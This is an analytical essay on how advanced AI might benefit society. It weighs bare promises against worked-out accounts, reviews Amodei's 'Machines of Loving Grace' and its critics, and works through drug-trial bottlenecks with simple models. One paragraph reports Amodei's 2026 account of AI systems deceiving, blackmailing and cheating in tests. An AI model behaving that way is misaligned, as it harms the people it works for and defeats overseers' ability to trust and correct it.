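# Serious accounts of how advanced AI could benefit society

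## What separates a serious account from a bare promise

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring society large benefits, such as cures for diseases, cheap energy, faster science, better schooling, more wealth and less drudgery. Most of these hopes concern advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Far fewer people have tried to explain how the benefits would come about, how fast, for whom and under what conditions. They include economists, doctors, philosophers, forecasters and some of the people who build the systems.

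Speakers often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it differently. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, collects two looser definitions. OpenAI's is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Google's is AI that aims to mimic the abilities of the human brain, with no threshold for success. Superintelligence is a stronger term for AI that far exceeds people, or large organisations of people, in nearly all cognitive work. These differences matter for claims about benefits because a system that can do the average office job would probably change medicine much less than one that out-thinks the best biologists.

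A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed or size of the overall result, however fast the other steps become. For example, if doctors must follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug works, designing the molecule in an afternoon saves little time. A baseline is what would have happened without the AI. The transition is the period between today and the good state that an account describes.

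### Short promises

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, compares this with a letter to the same investors in which Anthropic's founders wrote of "potentially curing" such diseases and of bringing cures within reach. Two months earlier, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, Amodei had predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. These claims differ considerably in strength, because a disease can persist long after it becomes curable. Tuberculosis has been curable since the middle of the last century and still kills more than a million people a year.

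Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, has talked of an "end of disease" within the next decade. On a podcast in April 2026, he said that if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, done more things like AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes) and "maybe cured cancer or something like that". He was expressing regret about the commercial race in chatbots, as Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* explains, rather than making a forecast.

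It would be unfair to judge an interview remark as an essay, but a reader can reasonably ask whether a longer account supports it. Amodei has also written a long essay on the subject that names limits. Hassabis heads Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the company must still take its candidates through clinical testing to show that they are safe and work.

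The sceptics' replies have been just as short. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called Amodei's timetable impossible. In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, recalls a technology leader telling him that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. Leiden called this "complete BS". His reason was that Vertex, according to Shrivastav, had evaluated about 50 AI firms on analysing 10,000 compounds, and none independently produced a viable drug. That is evidence about the tools those firms had at the time, but only weak evidence about a system that could do a good biologist's whole job.

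Worked-out accounts are scarcer than either promises or dismissals. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes positive visions as "in short supply" compared with the many warnings of dystopia. Incentives probably explain part of this, since a promise can attract investors without any analysis. The task is also hard, because an author has to combine guesses about technology with economics, medicine and politics, and then say what would count as a good result. People disagree about that far more than they do about what would count as a disaster.

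### A question asked in 2019

The complaint is older than current AI systems. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) wrote that speculation about huge benefits from AI was common but "superficial and conclusory", and often rested on hoped-for gains in a single area such as medical care or scientific research. They added that writers of dystopias often explained in some detail how the bad outcome would come about. They offered this contrast as an impression, and readers cannot check it because the footnote lists a few dystopian warnings but no optimistic writing. The statements of 2026 fit it well enough, though.

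The group drew their own question from history. Early advocates of market society, they recalled, expected it to bring equality as well as liberty, because it would break up aristocratic ranks. Industrial economies of scale then concentrated capital in few hands, and it took antitrust law and labour unions to restore some of the balance. The group asked whether AI could fulfil the early hope and be "both liberator and equalizer" within democratic institutions and private property, and what that would require. They used backcasting, a method from energy planning in which one describes a desirable future and then reasons backwards to the conditions and steps that would lead there.

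Parson and colleagues proposed two technical features, one of which concerns how a system decides. Nearly all automated systems pick the action *a* with the highest expected value of *U(a, s)*, where *U* is a single scoring function and one set of probabilities covers the possible states of the world *s*. Robust decision-making, a method long used in other fields, looks instead for an action that performs acceptably over a wide range of states. The researchers stressed that the same method can handle uncertainty about goals by replacing the single *U* with a set *U₁, U₂, … Uₙ*, one for each view of what matters. For example, a city planning its buses would choose a timetable that is good enough under most forecasts of demand and most weightings of speed against coverage. It would reject a timetable that scored highest on one forecast and one weighting but did badly on many others.

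The group conjectured that AI built this way would be more pluralistic, and perhaps more equitable. They called this hopeful speculation and said that nobody had yet used the method in machine learning. Someone also has to decide what "acceptable" means, and a plan that satisfies most sets of values may fail the same minority every time.

The second feature concerns whom the systems serve. In 2019 the most prominent deployments belonged to firms with more power than the people they dealt with, such as Amazon with its buyers and vendors and Uber with its drivers. The group argued that the available evidence suggested these systems optimised for the firm and served users only when doing so helped the firm. They imagined replacing a few such systems with many agents, each serving one person as adviser, advocate and negotiator. Agents could also serve groups. For example, a drivers' collective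 might use one to bargain with several ride-sharing companies at once and keep part of the surplus that a monopoly would otherwise take.

Such an agent would have to pursue its user's interests and never its maker's, even where the user's wishes are ambiguous. It would have to distinguish a person's lasting values from passing impulses, and sometimes push back, while leaving the final decision to the person. It would also have to refuse to help a criminal find victims. Faithful agents can still produce bad results together, because hard bargaining often wins one side a larger share while shrinking the total or ruining the relationship. The group therefore wanted rules of fair dealing between agents, but admitted that precise rules would be very difficult to write.

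The social conditions are mostly about money and power. A system that hands its gains to users will not make its developers rich, so it needs another source of funding. The paper cites OpenAI as a cautionary example, because it took on a for-profit form when it could not raise enough capital without one. It suggests starting with philanthropy, crowd-sourcing and open-source development, then moving to subscriptions, disclosed fees or co-operative ownership. Established firms could sell attractive products at a loss until the newcomer fails. They also have an advantage in data, since purchases and time spent on a site are easier to record than a person's considered values. Governments might help with data ownership rules, limits on intellectual property or stricter antitrust enforcement.

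The paper presents its ideas as speculative and incomplete, the product of two days of discussion. Under its model, AI could still displace workers on a large scale, but the loss would be less destructive if people's incomes depended less on their jobs. The paper does not estimate how much liberty or equality anyone would gain, or how likely any of this is. But it gives a mechanism, names the obstacles and specifies who should benefit, which is considerably more than the bare promises do.

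### Benefits as a premise

Unexamined claims about AI's benefits have consequences when lawmakers reason from them. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, some 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then sorted passages of a few lines each into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs that senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

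Her quotations trace the first belief from one hearing to the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that his company was working on tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that there "are" enormously productive uses and listed curing cancer first. Leach concludes that senators dropped the uncertainty and treated the claims as proven. The example supports her conclusion but doesn't prove it, because Blumenthal also listed a modest use, the screening of X-rays, and remarked that the participants had hardly discussed the benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued success in building AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the whole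 US stock market. Russell did not explain in the hearing how he had reached that figure.

Her larger point is that if everyone already accepts that the benefits are tremendous, almost any present harm looks acceptable, and nobody has to ask whether a small group will collect most of the gains. That logic seems right, but it is harder to tell how far it governed these hearings, because Leach gives representative examples and does not count how often each theme occurs. She also counts 21 witnesses in one place and puts industry at "ten of sixteen" in another; ten of 21 would be slightly under half. Her finding about the hearings does not depend on her far more contestable claim that generative AI only copies patterns and will never live up to its promise.

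Some more careful documents also take the benefits of AI as given. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions "tremendous benefits," lists fields from agriculture to transportation, and then discusses how policy can unlock those benefits. This is partly excusable because the report is about regulation, but advice on weighing benefits against risks requires some idea of how large the benefits are.

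### Six questions

None of these writers poses all six of the following questions, but each question grows out of something they say or leave undone.

1. What capability does the author assume? Leach suggests this one, since the participants in the hearings credited AI with future cures without ever settling what they meant by AI. Existing systems, AGI and superintelligence support very different claims.
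2. By what mechanism does it help? This is the complaint of Parson and colleagues in positive form: a good outcome deserves the causal detail that writers give to bad ones.
3. What limits it? The drugmakers press this point when they answer that a promising molecule still has to pass through laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and approval.
4. How large is the gain, and against what baseline? Russell's $14 quadrillion gives a size and, in the hearing at least, no working. Hassabis has come closer to the right form with a claim that Shrivastav reports: AI could cut to a few weeks the drug discovery that traditionally takes a decade. That names both a gain and the present practice to measure it against, whether or not it proves true.
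5. Who receives it? Leach found the witnesses treating benefits as universal. People also disagree about who ought to come first. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that everything good follows from growth, with the research institute DAIR, which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and would refuse harmful systems even where they are feasible.
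6. How does society get there safely? A survey from 2026, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, finds that most visions lack a theory of transition. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) lists benefits in health, drug development, climate modelling and education, and concedes that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways".

An account that answers all six questions can still be wrong if its numbers are, but its answers give critics specific claims to check, such as the length of a trial or a growth rate.

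Someone who says only that "AI will cure cancer" is making a bare promise. The speaker doesn't specify whether "AI" means today's models or a system that surpasses every oncologist, or how it would help. Longworth (2026), in *Will AI cure cancer?*, reports cancer specialists discussing early detection, drug discovery and personalised care. These are three different ways to save lives, and early detection doesn't cure anyone by itself. The speaker also doesn't identify what is holding progress back. "Cancer" covers many diseases, and "cure" could mean one new drug, long survival for most patients or the end of deaths from cancer. Without a baseline, nobody can separate AI's contribution from the progress medicine would have made anyway. The speaker also leaves out whether patients in poor countries would get the treatment, and what else such a capable system might do before the treatment reached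 them.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to answer such questions, and the results do not all deserve the same kind of trust. Some researchers list the steps of work in a field such as biology and ask which ones more intelligence would speed up. This is good for finding bottlenecks, but the projected speeds are mostly judgement. Economists build growth models that give definite numbers for the size of the gain, but these vary widely with assumptions about how readily AI can replace human work in each task. Welfare calculations then convert income and years of life into a common measure and account for who gets them, and the results depend heavily on the weights the author chooses.

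Trials and field studies compare people who use AI with similar people who do not, so the baseline is measured. But they can only test existing systems, and results for a tutoring program or a diagnostic aid may not apply to advanced AI. Experiments on group deliberation have the same strength and weakness. Surveys record what experts and the public expect. Written scenarios put events in order and can reveal unexplained steps, but a plausible scenario is not evidence that its events are likely. Philosophers ask what people would do with their lives if nobody needed their work, and how a society could aim at a good future while its members disagree about what is good. Data cannot settle those questions, but any estimate of how much AI would benefit people depends on assumptions about the answers.

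## Projection from named limits: Amodei's essay and its critics

Amodei's short promises about cancer and Alzheimer's are based on a longer argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on what could happen in the five to ten years after very capable AI arrives. He assumes that such AI will arrive and that people will keep it safe. He then lists the things that extra intelligence cannot speed up, and estimates how fast progress would be despite them. He calls the results guesses, and suggests that a group of experts in biology, economics and international relations should write a better version.

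### Powerful AI and what holds it back

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can use the same tools as a person working remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

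Amodei sets a high bar for powerful AI. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Powerful AI falls between the two, closer to ASI if its millions of copies cooperate well. The essay therefore forecasts the five to ten years after such a system exists, not the effects of the chatbots of 2024. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

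Amodei's main idea comes from the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of labour or capital adds while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. He proposes asking how much, and over what period, greater intelligence helps with a task before something else runs short. He names five things that can run short.

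- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. A cancer cure may therefore need a minimum time that no amount of intelligence reduces.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
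- **Intrinsic complexity.** When three bodies pull on one another by gravity, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. Vastly more computing power predicts their paths only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many things that work technically. Amodei's examples are nuclear power and supersonic flight, which he thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back.
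- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei regards only the physical laws as permanent limits. He thinks that, given time, intelligence can find ways around much of the rest, for instance by developing cell cultures from which researchers can learn what they now learn from live animals, or by improving the system of clinical trials. This is plausible, but it makes his scheme harder to test, because he seldom says when he expects a particular limit to stop holding.

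### How ten years become a hundred

Biology is the only field in which Amodei takes his argument as far as a numerical estimate. He worked in biology and neuroscience before turning to AI, and he starts from the claim that a tiny number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, drive most of the progress in those fields. He lists CRISPR (a method of editing genes), genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He estimates that scientists make about one such discovery a year and credits these discoveries with more than half of all progress in biology.

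Amodei then argues that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long waits for experiments. Many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR is part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so lack of money was not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. At ten times the current rate, five to ten years would bring the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

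Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, but he doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. The obstacle is a delay rather than a limit on the rate of progress. Each round of animal experiments takes a fixed amount of time, new microscopes take time to design and build, and researchers need several rounds because they can't deduce everything from the first. More copies of the AI can run more projects in parallel, but they can't make the first round finish sooner.

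The premises behind this vary in quality. Anyone can check the history of CRISPR, but the rate of one discovery a year and the share of "more than half" are estimates not based on any count, and Amodei himself calls the tenfold speed-up a guess. CRISPR is also a favourable example, because the key fact was known for decades before anyone noticed its use. Other discoveries need concepts that nobody has yet. Pethokoukis (2026), in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, describes a thought experiment from the DeepMind paper in which an AI is trained on everything people knew about physics before Newton and then asked for general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the AI would succeed. Nobody knows how many of biology's missing discoveries are like CRISPR rather than relativity.

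Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years also depends heavily on his remark that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. Suppose that these discoveries account for half of progress and that all other work continues at its old speed. If total progress is the sum of the two halves, a tenfold gain in the first raises the total 5.5 times. If instead every advance requires a discovery and then follow-up work that originally took just as long, the same gain makes the whole process less than twice as fast. The estimate holds only if AI speeds up the follow-up as well.

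Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. He also expects clinical trials to get shorter, because he attributes much of their slowness to measuring drugs that barely work, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is compatible with his timetable. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects to a similar argument he made in an interview. It says a better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but the trial won't necessarily run faster. There is also a circularity, because an AI must learn from human data before it can design good drugs, and much of that data comes from early trials.

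### Health and the mind

Amodei's biological predictions use what human scientists would have achieved unaided by the end of the century as an explicit baseline. Most optimistic writing about AI lacks one. He expects prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, elimination of most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most genetic disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

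Amodei gives a trend for a few of his predictions, so readers can check them. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades. If that continued, cancer mortality would fall by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. Amodei thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, which would take almost 150 years at this pace. He also expects the same reduction in new cases, although the trend covers only deaths. Eliminating "most cancer" is therefore a fair extrapolation if the trend holds and AI compresses progress as he expects, but the 95% figure also relies on a guess about what better tools would do.

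Amodei's claim that the human lifespan could double is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century, so he calls another doubling "on trend". He also concedes that most of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, whereas the next would have to come from slowing ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years, which at least shows that animals have no general lifespan limit near ours. He adds in a footnote that even if science doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it yet.

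For neuroscience, Amodei reuses the multiplier from biology. He sees four routes to progress: new drugs and genetics, instruments that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, ideas borrowed from research on artificial neural networks, and behavioural therapies, perhaps with an AI coach. He guesses that together these would have cured or prevented most mental illness within a century without AI, so with AI it might take five to ten years. Here he has no measured trend comparable to the falling cancer death rate. Both the baseline and the multiplier are guesses, and he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He expects conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, possibly including psychopathy, to prove harder.

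### Poverty, politics and work

Amodei is less confident about who will have access to these benefits. Human constraints limit an economy far more than a laboratory, and in many poor countries corruption and poverty worsen each other. He is most hopeful about health, where governments and charities have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. Some inventions also make delivery easier. A single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers from treating each new infection, and releasing altered mosquitoes might remove the need to treat people individually. He thinks perhaps half of the AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

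Amodei's "dream scenario" for income is growth of 20% a year across the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technology. The first half has a precedent in the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, but the second has no precedent of comparable size. He says this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years, and much of the rest of the developing world above the present American level.

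Amodei's scenario would be an astonishing result, but it doesn't quite reach the income levels he describes, even if every assumption holds. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a head, annual growth of 20% gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per head is around $13,000, so Africa would need slightly more than ten years to match it even if its population stayed constant. To pass the American figure of $75,000 in ten years, a country would have to start above $12,000, and most developing countries are well below that.

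On peace and government, Amodei sees "no strong reason" for AI to favour democracy in the way he thinks it favours health. It can improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as public debate. He proposes an "entente" in which democracies secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly, keep key equipment from their adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that support them. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". Within democracies, he imagines AI that helps judges be more consistent, finds common ground between citizens, and gets people the public services they are legally entitled to. He gives no sizes or dates for these proposals, and admits that they are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

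Amodei discusses work and meaning last, and says he has no clear answers. He thinks people find meaning mostly in relationships and in difficult pursuits, whether or not a machine could do better. Work worries him more. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to grow and keep almost everyone employed. But he expects AI to eventually become so capable and cheap that this stops working. He mentions a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and says that nobody has yet done a good job of envisioning what should come next.

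### Benefits at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise the human constraints most. They regard AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as one of two possible futures, in which AI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. On this view, benefits arrive as fast as hospitals, firms and public agencies change how they work, however quickly the laboratories make progress.

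Good economics supports this. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in *Noema*, Weyl, Evans and White cite research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on general-purpose technologies, which have uses almost everywhere. These technologies create broad value only after heavy investment in new processes, skills and reorganisation. In a footnote, Amodei names the same field as the closest economists have come to his own question. So both sides accept the limit but disagree about how restrictive it is.

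Amodei replies in part that health workers and patients generally do take up new medicines once regulators approve them, and that mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. The technologies that stall tend to be those that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power. As a rough rule, then, a pill should spread quickly, a power station slowly, and a reformed court or school perhaps slowest of all. Cost may not be the main obstacle either. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost slightly under $1,000 in ten years.

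Hospitals would still have to be reorganised, though, even if AI made reasoning plentiful. The "compressed century" is mainly a claim about discovery, while Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about use, so both could be right. Biologists might make a hundred years of discoveries in ten, and health systems might then need decades to absorb them. In that case Amodei's research forecast would hold, but the disease-free childhoods he pictures would come much later than he hopes, particularly in poor countries.

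Weyl, Evans and White similarly complain that the people who build AI have detailed plans for making systems more capable and aligning them with human values, but only list the social domains that need "reimagining" without examining what that would take. They are responding directly to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, rather than to the 2024 essay. Amodei's 2026 piece compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello, so he and his critics agree that institutions are much too slow. Weyl and colleagues want far more work on the institutions themselves, which they call "reverse alignment". Without it, they expect higher productivity that does not make most people more secure, decisions that are easier to automate than to justify, and governments whose new powers outgrow the checks on them.

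The charge applies to some parts of *Machines of Loving Grace* but not others. The plan for malaria has a mechanism, down to which mosquitoes someone would release. The section on government mostly lacks one. It doesn't say who would build the system that tells people what the state owes them, or how someone would appeal a wrong answer. India's experience shows why these details matter. Weyl and colleagues describe India Stack, a set of public digital services that includes biometric identity for more than 1.3 billion people and free instant payments. It brought hundreds of millions of people into the financial system, but when the identity check failed, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. An AI that handles benefits would also need to establish who people are, and could fail them in the same way.

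Amodei could answer that AI will help design better institutions. His framework allows for this, but it is the framework's least supported step. According to the critics, the institutional changes that went with industrialisation and electrification took decades of deliberate investment. A better design for a welfare office does not by itself provide the money, trained staff or political majority needed to set it up.

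### Superintelligent but not omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, caution that even if progress continues far beyond the human level, ASI would not necessarily be omnipotent, nor would it certainly be able to "cure" ageing, rearrange matter with nanobots or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. They do not deny that these things are possible. Their caution applies mainly to one of Amodei's predictions, the one about lifespan, and he does not guarantee that people will ever be able to live as long as they want. He also places the copying of human minds into computers, another item on the DeepMind list, outside his ten-year window.

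Pethokoukis doubts that the caution reflects modest expectations. He suspects that the researchers think ASI is quite capable of "all that science fictional stuff", and points out that Hassabis, who runs their company, has talked of mining asteroids and of a world of radical abundance. But Hassabis's remarks are evidence of his own views, not those of the paper's fourteen authors, and they are little help in judging whether the paper's reasoning is sound.

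Another passage in the paper bears more directly on Amodei's multiplier. AI adds to research effort, but many fields need ever more effort to keep advancing at the same rate. The long-run result depends on which grows faster, and the difference is hard to measure early on. If the next CRISPR is harder to find than the last, ten times the effort will yield fewer than ten times the discoveries. Amodei would reply that hundreds of such discoveries are already waiting to be made. Ten a year for ten years would use up about 100, so if he is right about the number, depletion should not slow discovery within the period he projects. His evidence that so many remain is the history of CRISPR and his own experience as a biologist.

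Some readers find the projection too timid. If millions of AI geniuses can design better robots and instruments, they might speed up the experiments whose slowness limits the estimate to a century of progress. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues more generally against the claim that AI must stay weak because of computational complexity, the steep rise in computing power that many problems demand as they get larger. Even with diminishing returns to computing, a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionately large results. This is true in a contest, where a slightly better player can win nearly every game, but it is less clear that such an advantage helps when an experiment has to wait two years for a mouse to grow old.

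### What Amodei has written since

In 2024 Amodei set aside the dangers of AI to describe a world in which everything had gone right. He thought market forces made many of the benefits close to inevitable "unless the risks derail everything". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, is about those risks. It describes five kinds of danger that humanity must first get through: AI systems that act against people, terrorists and others who use AI to destroy, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, and the side effects of very rapid change. He still says that "our odds are good" and that a hugely better world lies beyond them. But he finds it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power they are about to receive.

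The new essay also casts doubt on the old one's assumption that AI would behave. In 2024 he wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. By 2026 he describes ample evidence that AI systems are hard to control, including deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He has also revised the timing. In 2024 he expected AI that improves AI to matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would still slow progress. Now he reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. The two statements are compatible, since a smarter system still has to wait for the results of experiments on mice. But the country of geniuses could arrive before anyone has prepared for it, and the good outcome depended on that preparation.

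Amodei has also become more pessimistic about jobs. In the 2024 essay, he expected almost everyone to still have work for a time after powerful AI arrives. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he repeated a prediction that AI would eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years.

In September 2026 he went further with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. This changes the tradeoff in the first essay. If developers slow down, the decade in which that essay expected cures will start later, and people whom an earlier cure would have saved will die in the meantime. If they don't, the systems may arrive before anyone can rely on them, and the compressed century may never happen. Amodei evidently now thinks the second danger is greater.

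### A company head's case for his own product

Amodei runs a company that sells the technology whose promise he describes in his long essay, and he acknowledges this conflict of interest. He says he had said little about AI's benefits before 2024 partly because AI companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". He adds that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

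His later warnings don't remove the conflict of interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the January essay counts AI companies among the sources of risk, which Amodei concedes is awkward for a chief executive to say. Quartz reads the same essay as partly "a positioning statement". Both readings can be right, because warning that a product could endanger civilisation also implies that it is powerful enough to be very valuable. The entente strategy would also suit an American AI company, since democracies would build quickly and keep chips from their rivals.

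Amodei's spending gives some idea of what he believes. In February 2026 he told an interviewer why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of computing capacity for mid-2027 (Fortune, 2026). He said the world could not produce that much, and if the country of geniuses came a year later than planned, "You go bankrupt." He stands to gain if others believe in an early date, but he won't risk the company on it. The critics have industry ties too. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and Evans is also a researcher at Google.

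Amodei's motive matters most where readers can't check his claims. Anyone can redo the sums on cancer deaths or African incomes, whatever his stake in the answer, but the tenfold multiplier rests largely on his own judgement as a former biologist. In the essay, he makes it conditional on powerful AI existing and everything going right, and says some rare cancers would probably persist even then. The line he gave prospective shareholders, in which cancer becomes a relic in less than a decade, leaves out the conditions and the surviving cancers.

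## Disease: which steps AI can shorten

Amodei's tenfold estimate is about discoveries, and in medicine a discovery is only the start. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it and test the most promising ones in cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. After that, someone still has to make the drug, pay for it and get it to patients.

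### From target to patient

The laboratory and animal work takes four to seven years, according to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, and the human trials take another 10.5 on average. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these figures for each phase and credits them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | What doctors want to learn | People | Duration | Share that moves on |
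|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying these shares gives an overall pass rate of about 6%. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites 7.9%, and the consultancy McKinsey says 10 to 12%. Much of the disagreement comes from Phase 3. Ruxandra Teslo, co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, puts the average Phase 3 pass rate at about 58% in her essay for Asimov Press, twice the figure in the table. By any of these estimates, roughly nine in ten drugs that looked good in animals later fail.

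Estimates of how long trials take also vary. The three phases in the table add up to six or seven years at most, and OpenAI puts the average for trials at nearly 7.5. Owl Posting's estimate of 10.5 years probably includes more of the planning and waiting between phases. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* says trial timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade.

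ITIF puts the research cost of a new drug, including later work on new uses and doses, at up to $2.83 billion, or $4.04 billion counting the 10.5% a year that investors could have earned elsewhere. Most of the money probably goes to testing. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so trial spending is about $2.8 billion per approval. This overstates the cost somewhat, because companies also test existing drugs for new uses and other countries approve drugs that the FDA does not. At McKinsey's figure of more than $40,000 per patient, a large trial with 3,000 patients costs more than $120 million.

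Since the 1950s, the cost of bringing a drug to market has doubled about every nine years after inflation, according to Teslo's summary in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*. The biotechnologist Jack Scannell described this trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law (Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards). Basic biology made enormous progress over the same decades, so better science alone has not made drugs cheaper.

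### Ten times faster, and then what?

Suppose, in round numbers, that discovery and animal tests take *D* = 5 years, and trials and approval take *C* = 10. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster, the time to an approved drug is

*T = D/s + C.*

With *s* = 10, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Even instant discovery would leave 10 years.

Now take 100 candidates that enter trials. Say 50% pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, 60% of those pass phase 3, and the regulator approves 90% of what is left. The number of approved drugs is

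*100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 8.1.*

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result.

| What AI changes | Years to approval | Approved drugs per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 8.1 |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 10 | 8.1 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 60% | 15 | 16.2 |
| All three | 5.5 | 16.2 |

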